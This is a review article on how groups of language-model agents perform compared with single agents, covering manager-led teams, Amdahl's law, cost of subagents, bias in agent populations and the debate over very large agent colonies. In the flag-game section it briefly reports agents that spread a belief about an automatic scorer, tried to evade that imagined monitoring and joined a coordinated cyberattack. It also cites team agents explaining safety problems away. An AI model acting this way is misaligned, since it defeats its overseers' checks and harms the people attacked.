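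The records of individual runs may help explain why the results for financial analysis and planning differed so much. A single agent judging a merger had to search the news, then company filings and then other sources, and it covered none of them in depth. In a centralised group, three agents separately covered regulatory news, filings and the effect on operations, and the manager combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafting a diorite wall looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and finished in three turns. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two roles were unnecessary, because the lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory.

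Groups with a manager outscored the independent group on five of the six benchmarks. On PlanCraft, adding a manager raised the score by two thirds, but that was still only half of what one agent scored. On Finance Agent, the independent group had already gained 57% without exchanging messages, so most of the benefit there came from having several agents research the question. The independent group is also easy to beat because it doesn't take a vote.

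It is unclear how well the study held computation equal. Kim and colleagues report matching all systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but they also report that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised groups. Because the two had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), they could not have differed so much on that measure if they had used equal numbers of tokens. Kim and colleagues may therefore have matched the tokens that systems were allowed to use, while the groups actually used more. If so, the groups' losses are stronger evidence against them, and some of their gain in financial analysis may come from extra computation.

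### What a manager catches

Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread within each kind of group. They used the tokens in each run's records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. With a single agent set at 1, the estimate was 4.4 for centralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones.

Independent groups failed on 63.0% of tasks overall and single agents on 53.4%, so the groups' failure rate was 1.18 times the single agents'. The 17-fold figure above is a different measure, though a reader could easily take it to mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at between 1.1 and 1.3 and present the two measures as complementary.

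Managers seem to help most by reducing omissions. Single agents failed to use something they had already established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%. The rate was 24.1% in independent groups and 8.3% in centralised ones, where the manager compared the members' findings before combining them. Errors such as misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where more channels gave agents more opportunities to misunderstand one another.

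A managed group may not need its strongest model as manager. On the web-research benchmark, groups with strong workers and a weak manager did better than groups with weak workers and a strong manager in all three model families. Zhou and colleagues' star networks worked best with the strongest model at the centre, but their agents all answered the same question. In delegated research, the workers find the evidence, so a good manager can do little if their findings are poor.

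### Predicting when a group will do better

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a weighted sum of measured properties, to all 260 results. Its 20 parameters cover the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, one agent's score on the same task, several measures of coordination, and combinations of these. Two of the terms contain the number of agents and determine the point at which groups stop paying off. Together they give

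effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × (one agent's score)

where the score is in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. If one agent already does better than that, adding agents should lower the score.

The rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. The full regression picked the best of the five architectures for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 54% for a model that used only general ability and 20% for a random choice. But these configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and when the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the regression predicted its success rates poorly. They call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling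 principle".

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than these percentages suggest. Results from the same benchmark resemble one another, so the study has only six largely separate sources of evidence. After a correction for this, the term with the coefficient of −0.236 was no longer clearly different from zero. One agent's score remained a strong predictor, but its coefficient is positive, which mainly means that tasks easy for one agent are easy for groups too. A second term also survived the correction and does support a threshold, since a high single-agent score was worth less in architectures where errors spread further.

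The position of the threshold is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Decentralised groups gained on office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9%, and centralised groups lost on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scored 34.4%.

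Including the coordination measures improved the regression's predictions only slightly. The full regression explained 37.3% of the variance in scores in held-out configurations, compared with 36.0% for a version that used only general ability, tools and the number of agents. The researchers used a single value of each coordination measure per architecture for every benchmark, so the regression can't separate the effect of spreading errors from the effects of other differences between the five architectures.

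### Amdahl's law

Much of the contrast between financial analysis and Minecraft comes from how much of a job several agents can do at the same time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) uses a formula for this from computer science, where engineers have long spread work over many machines.

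Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible gain in speed. If *p* is the share of the work that can be divided and *s* the number of agents, then

speed-up = 1 / [ (1 − *p*) + *p* / *s* ]

If 80% of a ten-hour job can be divided among agents, four agents can do those eight hours of work in two. The other two hours of work must happen in sequence, so the job takes four hours instead of ten. Amdahl's law gives the same speed-up, 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/4) = 2.5. However many agents are added, the job still takes at least two hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. The law leaves out the time agents spend on coordination, and it covers only speed, so a fast group may still produce bad work.

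To test the law, Mieczkowski and colleagues gave groups of one to five agents three programming jobs: a library of mathematical functions, a data analysis and a drawing. Each job had 20 subtasks with automatic tests and came in three versions, which differed in how many subtasks had to wait for others. All agents in a group ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

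| Version | Dependencies among the 20 subtasks | Divisible share | Greatest speed-up with five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 18 independent | 0.9 | 3.57 |
| Mixed | 10 independent, 10 in a chain | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Highly serial | 16 interdependent | 0.2 | 1.19 |

When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the three versions ranked in the predicted order, and the serial jobs gained almost nothing from extra agents. On the highly parallel jobs, the average speed-up was 2.19, significantly below the law's limit. Claude's groups came close to that limit, but the other two models' groups fell clearly short, so the law worked well as an upper limit but overestimated the speed-up for those two models.

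### Assigned work and self-organised work

In a second experiment, the agents had to agree among themselves on who would do what. The median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organised group took about 14% longer than one agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's files, and started subtasks before the parts they depended on existed.

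Self-organised groups also sent more messages, and the number grew with group size, as the theory of distributed computing predicts. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk. Five agents form 10 pairs, whereas a manager with four workers needs only four channels.

Assigned work had one predicted weakness, which is that no other agent can take over a slow agent's subtasks. Agents with fixed assignments waited longer for the slowest agent in each round (a median of 2.64 seconds beyond the average, compared with 1.42 without them), and the waits were longer when subtasks depended on one another.

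Mieczkowski and colleagues call the two arrangements centralised and decentralised, but the centralised one had no manager in the sense used by Kim and colleagues. The researchers made the assignments themselves, knowing all the dependencies. A model in charge would have to spend time and tokens working out the dependencies, and might get them wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the value of a sound division of labour, but little evidence about whether an agent can produce one. A study by He and colleagues found a similar difference in the resources used between hubs that agents negotiated and hubs that the researchers chose.

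Dividing the work also used many more tokens. On serial jobs with fixed assignments, groups generated on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight. A group of eight can still use more tokens in total than a smaller group. If four agents use 200,000 tokens each and eight use 150,000 each, the total rises from 800,000 to 1.2 million.

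### Groups of 10 to 80 agents building a game

Anthropic tested roles and hierarchy in much larger groups. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the instructions told the agents to form teams and work together. Another prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

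The instructions made little difference. In all three versions, the games ran too fast or too slowly for people, had baffling interfaces and were hard to learn. But because every game was bad, a modest benefit from roles or hierarchy would have been hard to see. Anthropic also did not have a single agent build the same game for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether any of the groups did better than one agent would have.

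The choice of model mattered much more. Anthropic measured coordination partly by the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the group merged into the common version. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of code written by other agents in the files an agent worked on. For example, an agent that wrote 20 lines of a 100-line file scores 0.8 for that file.

As groups of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents grew, they merged a much smaller share of their changes. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Merge rate and work on shared files don't measure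 quality, and Sonnet 5's games were also poor.

Telling agents to obey a chief executive gives it authority but doesn't guarantee that it will divide the work well or check it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) offers some evidence that a role works better when it carries a specific duty. The study covered ten consulting proposals and two software projects, one of them a system for prioritising patients with suspected sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to explain such problems away or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, or having a coordinator write down the safety requirements, brought teams back to the behaviour of a single agent. Asking the agents to criticise one another's work or to coordinate in a group chat did not reliably help.

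### What a manager with subagents costs

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell tools that let a lead agent delegate to subagents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) measured the effect of this delegation. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, both alone and leading a team of up to five subagents at a time. Automated testers clicked through every application, and the score is the share of tests passed.

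| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost per app, one agent | Cost per app, team | Median minutes, one agent | Median minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

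Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant (*p* = 0.005, 95% interval 2.3 to 12.4 points), and it remained significant after correction for four comparisons. The other differences ranged from −0.3 to +3.4 points and could be due to chance.

Sol's gain is an exception to the 45% rule, since a single Sol agent already scored 77.6%. But the rule is for comparisons at equal computation, and this team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent. A single Sol agent at maximum effort scored higher than the medium-effort team, but cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. A user could also have switched to one Opus agent at medium effort, which scored 91.5%, higher than either Sol team, and cost $4.08.

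The two leads managed their subagents differently. Sol split each application among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. At maximum effort, this cut the running time by a factor of 1.39, the speedup Amdahl's law would give for five agents if 35% of the work could be done in parallel. Opus usually began by writing a document that specified how the parts would fit together, then ran builders and testers in successive waves. Its teams took longer than one agent because each wave had to wait for the previous one to finish.

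Much of the extra cost came from reading, because the software resends each subagent's whole context with every call to the model. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application and the lead agent read 17 million, compared with 55 million for an agent working alone.

### Matching the structure to the task

How easily a task can be divided explains the largest differences. Groups gained in financial analysis and on highly parallel programming, where agents could finish their parts separately. They did worse than single agents in Minecraft and gained almost no speed on serial programming. Software projects fall in between, since agents can write the parts separately but the parts have to fit together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding agents did worse together than one did alone, and Kim and colleagues'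 groups did slightly worse than one agent at software repair. Opus's document on how the parts fit together addresses this difficulty, but it has to be written before the parallel work starts, which increases the share of the work that can't be divided.

Structure can also help on a problem that is hard to divide, provided agents can check a proposed answer. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. Agents that collaborate from the start tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early. The phased organisation explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer. It solved five more problems than the ordinary team, but this counts as a benefit of structure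 only to the extent that both used similar computation. The result fits the link Pappu and colleagues found between demonstrability and the gains of a team with learned strategies. The agents building fantasy games could test whether their code ran, but could not reliably judge whether a person would enjoy the result.

The best structure can differ even between tasks of the same general kind. Lattimer and colleagues ran the same ten agents as one group and as several separate teams on a set of tasks called ProgramLab. The better arrangement varied by task and scored up to 13 points higher than the other.

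Structure should matter most when a job exceeds what one agent can read. The web applications did not exceed that limit, since single agents passed 78% to 92% of the tests. A team could add little, and using one meant paying for several agents to read the same material. In the DocSweep experiment by He and colleagues, no agent could open all the relevant documents, and the outcome depended largely on how the work was divided.

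## Collective behaviour in large populations

Thousands of agents can interact without a manager, a division of labour or the need to produce a joint answer. Such a population may still behave as a unit, with its members' actions coordinated in ways that no single agent's behaviour explains. This coordination may or may not make the population better at solving problems.

### Synergy between two random bits

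Synergy has its own meaning in information theory. Suppose a computer draws two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a third bit is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that sees only one of the two bits learns nothing about their exclusive-or, because whichever value it sees, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. It needs both bits to know the answer.

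Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each of the two random bits has zero mutual information with the exclusive-or, and the pair has one full bit. The usual decomposition splits what two sources tell about a target into four parts:

information from both = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic

For the exclusive-or, the whole bit is synergistic. If both sources were instead copies of the target, the whole bit would be redundant, because either source alone would determine the target.

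This synergy depends on how the sources relate to the target, and a group can have it and still score badly. If two agents each hold one random bit and never compare bits, they will guess the exclusive-or of the two correctly only half the time. The target may also be something other than a right answer, such as the group's next mistake.

Salahshour (2026), in *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence*, works out a case in which informational synergy does raise the score. Two senders help a receiver answer a yes-or-no question. Both see the same clue, which is wrong with probability *ε*, and each also sees a private random bit. With probability *ρ*, the private bits match when the clue is right and differ when it is wrong, so their exclusive-or reveals the clue's errors. Otherwise the private bits are unrelated. If the senders may transmit two bits in total, their greatest possible gain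 over one sender with the same two bits is

gain = ½ × [*ρ* − (1 − 2*ε*)], or zero if this is negative

If the clue is wrong 10% of the time, the pair gains 10 percentage points at *ρ* = 1, 5 points at *ρ* = 0.9, and nothing at 0.8 or below. Each sender looks the same in all three cases when tested alone, so individual tests can't show whether the members would make a good team.

Salahshour also tried this with trained classifiers. Two networks that each saw half of a handwritten digit made about half as many errors as the best single sender with the same six bits. Pairs of language models that each read half of an encyclopedia abstract never beat the single sender by more than 0.58 points.

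### Ten agents guessing a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for informational synergy in groups playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know the others' guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

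Agents do badly in this game when they all do the same thing. Suppose the target is 300 and each of ten agents guesses 40, for a total of 400. If every agent responds to "too high" by guessing 20, the total falls to 200, and if they all go back to 40, it returns to 400. The group would win if five agents stayed at 40 and five dropped to 20. Groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into complementary roles like these.

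In preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, Riedl varied the group size from 3 to 15 and the temperature from 0 to 1. Each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%, which makes the odds for 15 agents little more than a third of those for three. The main experiment used groups of ten, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each also received a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

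Riedl's main measure asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' guesses do when each is taken separately:

excess = information in the group's error about its next error − sum over agents of the information in each agent's guess about that next error

A positive excess means that the total carries more information about the future than the separate guesses do when their information is added up. The measure can underestimate synergy. If several agents' guesses carry the same information, adding them up counts it several times, so the excess can be negative even when there is synergy. A second measure calculated, for pairs of agents, how much their two guesses jointly revealed about their next two guesses beyond what either revealed alone.

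Both measures can be positive by chance, especially in short games, so Riedl compared them with their values on scrambled versions of the same data. One version swapped guesses between agents, which destroys any lasting roles. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time relative to the others', which preserves each agent's own habits but breaks the alignment between agents. Riedl also removed the trend over time, because agents that all converge on a target will look connected even if each one ignores the rest.

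The groups passed these tests when all 600 experiments were pooled, with a result so strong that it would almost never arise by chance (*p* < 10⁻¹⁶). In single experiments, however, the main measure was significant at the 5% level only about 3.5% of the time, less often than expected by chance. The synergy is therefore too weak to detect in one group, and pooling so many tests would also magnify any small flaw in the scrambled comparison.

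The instructions changed how the agents coordinated. Personas made agents differ more consistently in how high they guessed or how fast they adjusted, and the instruction to consider others increased these differences further. One agent cited its persona's experience of herding cattle as a reason to start near the middle. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when agents were told to consider others. Even then, the third agent's guess added almost no information beyond the best pair, so the agents seem to have aligned with the shared feedback instead of forming more complicated arrangements.

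GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about as often in all three conditions, with no significant differences. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that members need to contribute different things and also work toward the same goal. A test of whether the instruction raised success by increasing synergy gave a borderline result (*p* = 0.053). Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 and did better with personas and the instruction, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting.

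Riedl does not claim that the group beats a single agent, and such a result would be surprising on this task. One agent that controlled the whole total could halve the range after each reply and find any number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses. Splitting the total among ten agents creates the coordination problem that the experiment measures.

### How group size changes a shared bias

The experiments of Flint et al. are a clear example of collective behaviour without collective intelligence, because their agents play a naming game that has no right answer. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees the other's choice and remembers its last five meetings. The population nearly always agrees on one word, although nothing rewards it for agreeing as a whole.

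Flint et al. tested populations of copies of four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and the Qwen model QwQ-32B) on 11 pairs of words chosen because they tend to reveal social bias. Running thousands of agents directly would have cost too much, but with two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. They therefore recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory. They then simulated populations from these probabilities, after checking that the simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

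In populations of 24 agents, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. Sometimes it magnified them, as when Llama and GPT agents chose between "American" and "Mexican". It also created preferences, as when agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed populations that favoured "African". And it reversed them between "straight" and "gay", where populations settled on the word that single agents had been less likely to choose. Which word a population favoured also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" and GPT and Llama populations on "his".

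A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't determine how it reacts to later experience. Suppose agents start with word A 60% of the time, but after a mismatch they are far more likely to switch from A to B than from B to A. Over many meetings, this switching can outweigh the initial preference and lead the population to settle on B. Testing one agent on a single choice would not reveal this effect.

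Size had a large and uneven effect. The table shows how often GPT populations settled on "African".

| Agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain population size, the outcome was always the same. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama reversed from "straight" to "gay" only in populations of six or more, so a test with five agents would have given the opposite result to one with 50.

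In a small population, a few chance matches can fill every agent's memory with the same word before any slight preference affects the outcome. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, calls this memetic drift, because one agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next. In a large population, the chance events average out and the preference determines the outcome. Condorcet's theorem relies on the same averaging, but here the averaging strengthens a preference that is neither right nor wrong.

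Flint et al. describe very large populations with an equation. Let *x*(*k*) be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*(*k*; *i*, *j*) be the chance that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

rate of change of *x*(*k*) = [ sum over *i* and *j* of *x*(*i*) × *x*(*j*) × *P*(*k*; *i*, *j*) ] − *x*(*k*)

The equation has no random term, so a given starting point always leads to the same outcome. For most models and word pairs, either only one consensus is stable, or both are stable but the starting point leads to the favoured one. The equation also explains why large Llama populations, unlike most, never settled on "less" or "more". Neither consensus was stable, so the agents kept drifting away from both.

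The populations in the study contained copies of one model, and any two agents could meet. Flint et al. haven't yet tested mixed populations or networks in which agents meet only their neighbours. The effect of population size remained when agents could add a short reason for their choice.

Agents that can see everyone's choices may fail to reach consensus when the group is too large. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, who showed each agent the others' choices between two meaningless options and asked it to choose again. Consensus became extremely unlikely above roughly 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached it with 1,000, the largest number tested. More capable models could generally reach consensus in larger groups. De Marzo told Öz that the result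 shows "a basic ingredient" of coordination, not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### A hidden flag and 4 to 128 agents

*Flag Game* (2026), by Pavlova and Tanaka of NTT Research and Harvard, adds a right answer to the task. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag and guesses which country it belongs to. In the version they used to study group size, one agent at a time sends its guess to another, which keeps up to eight messages in memory. All the agents were copies of GPT-4o.

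In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, NTT Research's own summary, Shaw describes groups of 4 to 128 agents. Accuracy rose up to 16 agents, was flat at 32 and then declined, and 128 agents did no better than far smaller groups. Shaw notes that the 16-agent figure is specific to this task, model and way of communicating.

In Pavlova and Tanaka's experiments, larger groups reached a wrong consensus less often than smaller ones but polarised more often. They count a run as a consensus if at least 85% of agents name one country, and as polarised if there is no consensus and at least two countries have 25% each. In one example with the French flag, a group of four agents had too little evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. A piece of the flag showing only red and white fits both countries, so adding agents can add support for the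 wrong country as well as the right one.

The decline depends partly on how Pavlova and Tanaka score a group, which is by the average share of agents that end with the right answer. If the right answer is France, and 60% of agents say France while 40% say Peru, the group scores 0.6, although a majority vote would return France. The results show that a smaller share of agents in large groups end with the right answer, but not that a majority vote would be wrong more often. The memory limit also matters. An agent that keeps eight messages can hold reports from half of the others in a group of 17, but only an eighth in a group of 65. A larger memory might change the group size at which the score peaks.

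When eight agents could all see one another's guesses, the best teams mixed GPT-4o with GPT-5.4. The two models were about equally accurate alone but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named countries that didn't fit what it had seen. With everyone's guesses visible, better instructions on how to weigh them raised the average share of right answers from 0.54 to 0.81. When agents talked only in pairs, the strongest encouragement to rely on others made them less accurate, because it also spread mistakes.

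Pavlova and Tanaka compare the game with the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents carried out a coordinated cyberattack. According to an independent investigation they cite, a few agents concluded from a paper about their test that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify unintended solutions. No such check existed, but the belief spread over a message board that carried more than 70,000 messages, and the effort to evade the imagined monitoring helped motivate the attack.

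### Two million agents on MoltBook

MoltBook is a social platform with more than two million AI agents, which write posts, comment and vote without a common task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Superminds Test* whether a population of this size becomes collectively intelligent without anyone organising it. They placed their own agents on the platform, disguised as ordinary members, to post problems and record the responses.

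The hardest tier of the test consisted of 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. An automatic judge checked whether any single comment gave the right answer, which resembles an any-member score, and whether the discussion as a whole reached it. The test compared these results with those of two models that MoltBook's agents often use, each answering alone.

| | All 2,158 questions | The 35 questions that drew comments |
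|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| MoltBook, at least one right comment | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| MoltBook, discussion as a whole | 0.14% | 8.6% |

MoltBook's scores on the full set are close to zero because 98.4% of the posts received no comment. On the 35 questions with comments, the discussions reached three right answers, against five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude. These differences are too small to show that a discussion among these agents is worse than one agent, but they are no evidence that it is better.

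Discussions can be useful without containing the answer, so Li and colleagues removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models. Three models improved by up to three questions, one stayed the same, and five got worse by up to four. Most of the comments (76.5%) were superficial or irrelevant.

The middle tier tested whether agents could combine information. One disguised agent posted a school mathematics problem, and others supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 drew no outside comment. On the other ten, 12 comments attempted a solution and 11 were right. In the easiest tier, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one in the sequence. Of 50 posts, 35 drew no response, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the rest continued the sequence correctly.

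The main limit was therefore low participation. Hardly any agents tried the mathematics, though those that did nearly always succeeded. Discussions elsewhere on MoltBook also seldom went beyond one round of replies, even under popular posts. In HiddenBench, by contrast, every agent takes part, and the difficulty lies in what each one says.

The result counts against the idea that putting many capable agents in one place is enough to produce collective intelligence. But it is weak evidence about how well those agents could work together if they had a reason to answer. A stranger's exam question on a social platform competes with many other posts, whereas the single models received each question directly and had to respond. Sending the questions to 100 MoltBook agents and requiring each to reply would test how well they collaborate when they can't miss or ignore a question.

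### The dispute over very large groups

Some writers expect the next large advance in AI to come from populations of agents. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, describes the frontier of AI as what a colony of models can accomplish together. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents whose abilities exceed those of any one model. A common argument for this view is an analogy with humans, who together solve problems that no individual could. The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) presents this argument in order to dispute it.

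Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the experiments so far don't support the hope that they can. More agents can work faster by tackling many problems at once, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, assume much larger benefits from parallel work than anyone has measured. Naam doubts that, without a major advance in how agents divide problems, even billions of copies of today's models would repeatedly make breakthroughs on the hardest ones.

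The table shows why the returns could shrink. It gives the chance that at least one agent solves a problem, assuming the agents work independently and each has a small chance of success.

| Chance per agent | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

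A group that grows from 1,000 agents to a million can solve the problems in the second row, but hardly improves on those in the third. If problems are spread evenly across these levels of difficulty, each tenfold increase in agents solves about the same number of additional problems. Copies of one model do worse because their errors are correlated.

The strongest reply is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years and carries a $1 million prize. The equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether smooth three-dimensional motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can and includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics'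 hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

This is a superhuman achievement by ordinary standards, and a very large group produced it. It also weakens Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. If a group does a century of work in four days, it solves problems that its members would in practice never finish alone. Such a speedup is possible only if almost all the work can run in parallel, since by Amdahl's law a job that is 99% parallelizable can run at most 100 times faster.

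The proof still doesn't show how much the group contributed. OpenAI used an unreleased internal model, which might have solved the problem with 100 agents or with a single agent that ran for longer. According to a VentureBeat headline linked in the introduction to Naam's essay, OpenAI also couldn't rule out a benefit from a researcher's private data. Mathematics also suits large groups unusually well, because a proof checker can pick out one correct proof among thousands of failures, so a user can obtain the pass@*n* score in practice.

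A different reply is that results from the agents tested so far might be a poor guide to later ones. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many groups consist of ordinary models with elaborate instructions, and predicts that developers will train future agents to cooperate. Results from He and colleagues offer some support, since training on a group's own messages moved their groups of 9B models from well below pass@*n* to well above it. Those groups had four members, so the gain may not extend to groups of thousands.

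### Experiments that could decide it

The most useful experiment would give one model the same set of unsolved but checkable problems with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. At each size, researchers would compare agents that communicate with agents that work independently, using the same total number of tokens, and would also let a single agent run for as long as practical. If Naam is right, performance on the hardest problems should level off in both groups as agents are added. If the opposing view is right, the communicating agents' lead should keep growing. Existing evidence stops far short of 10,000 agents. The largest teams that Wang and colleagues tried had 100 agents, and they did worse than teams of 64.

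Running the Navier–Stokes effort again with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate would test the group's contribution more directly. If one of them found the proof, the model's ability and the number of attempts would be enough to explain the success. If none did, the experiment would still need repeating, because a single run may fail by chance.

Forecasts also depend on whether better models can use larger groups. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual case for an explosion in technology is incomplete without measuring how quickly progress improves the ability to use more research effort at once. The flag game could provide a small version of this measurement. If stronger models, or models trained to cooperate, moved the peak from 16 agents to several hundred under the same rules, a fixed limit on group size would look less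 likely. If the peak stayed near 16 while single agents became more accurate, the limit would seem to lie in how the agents communicate.
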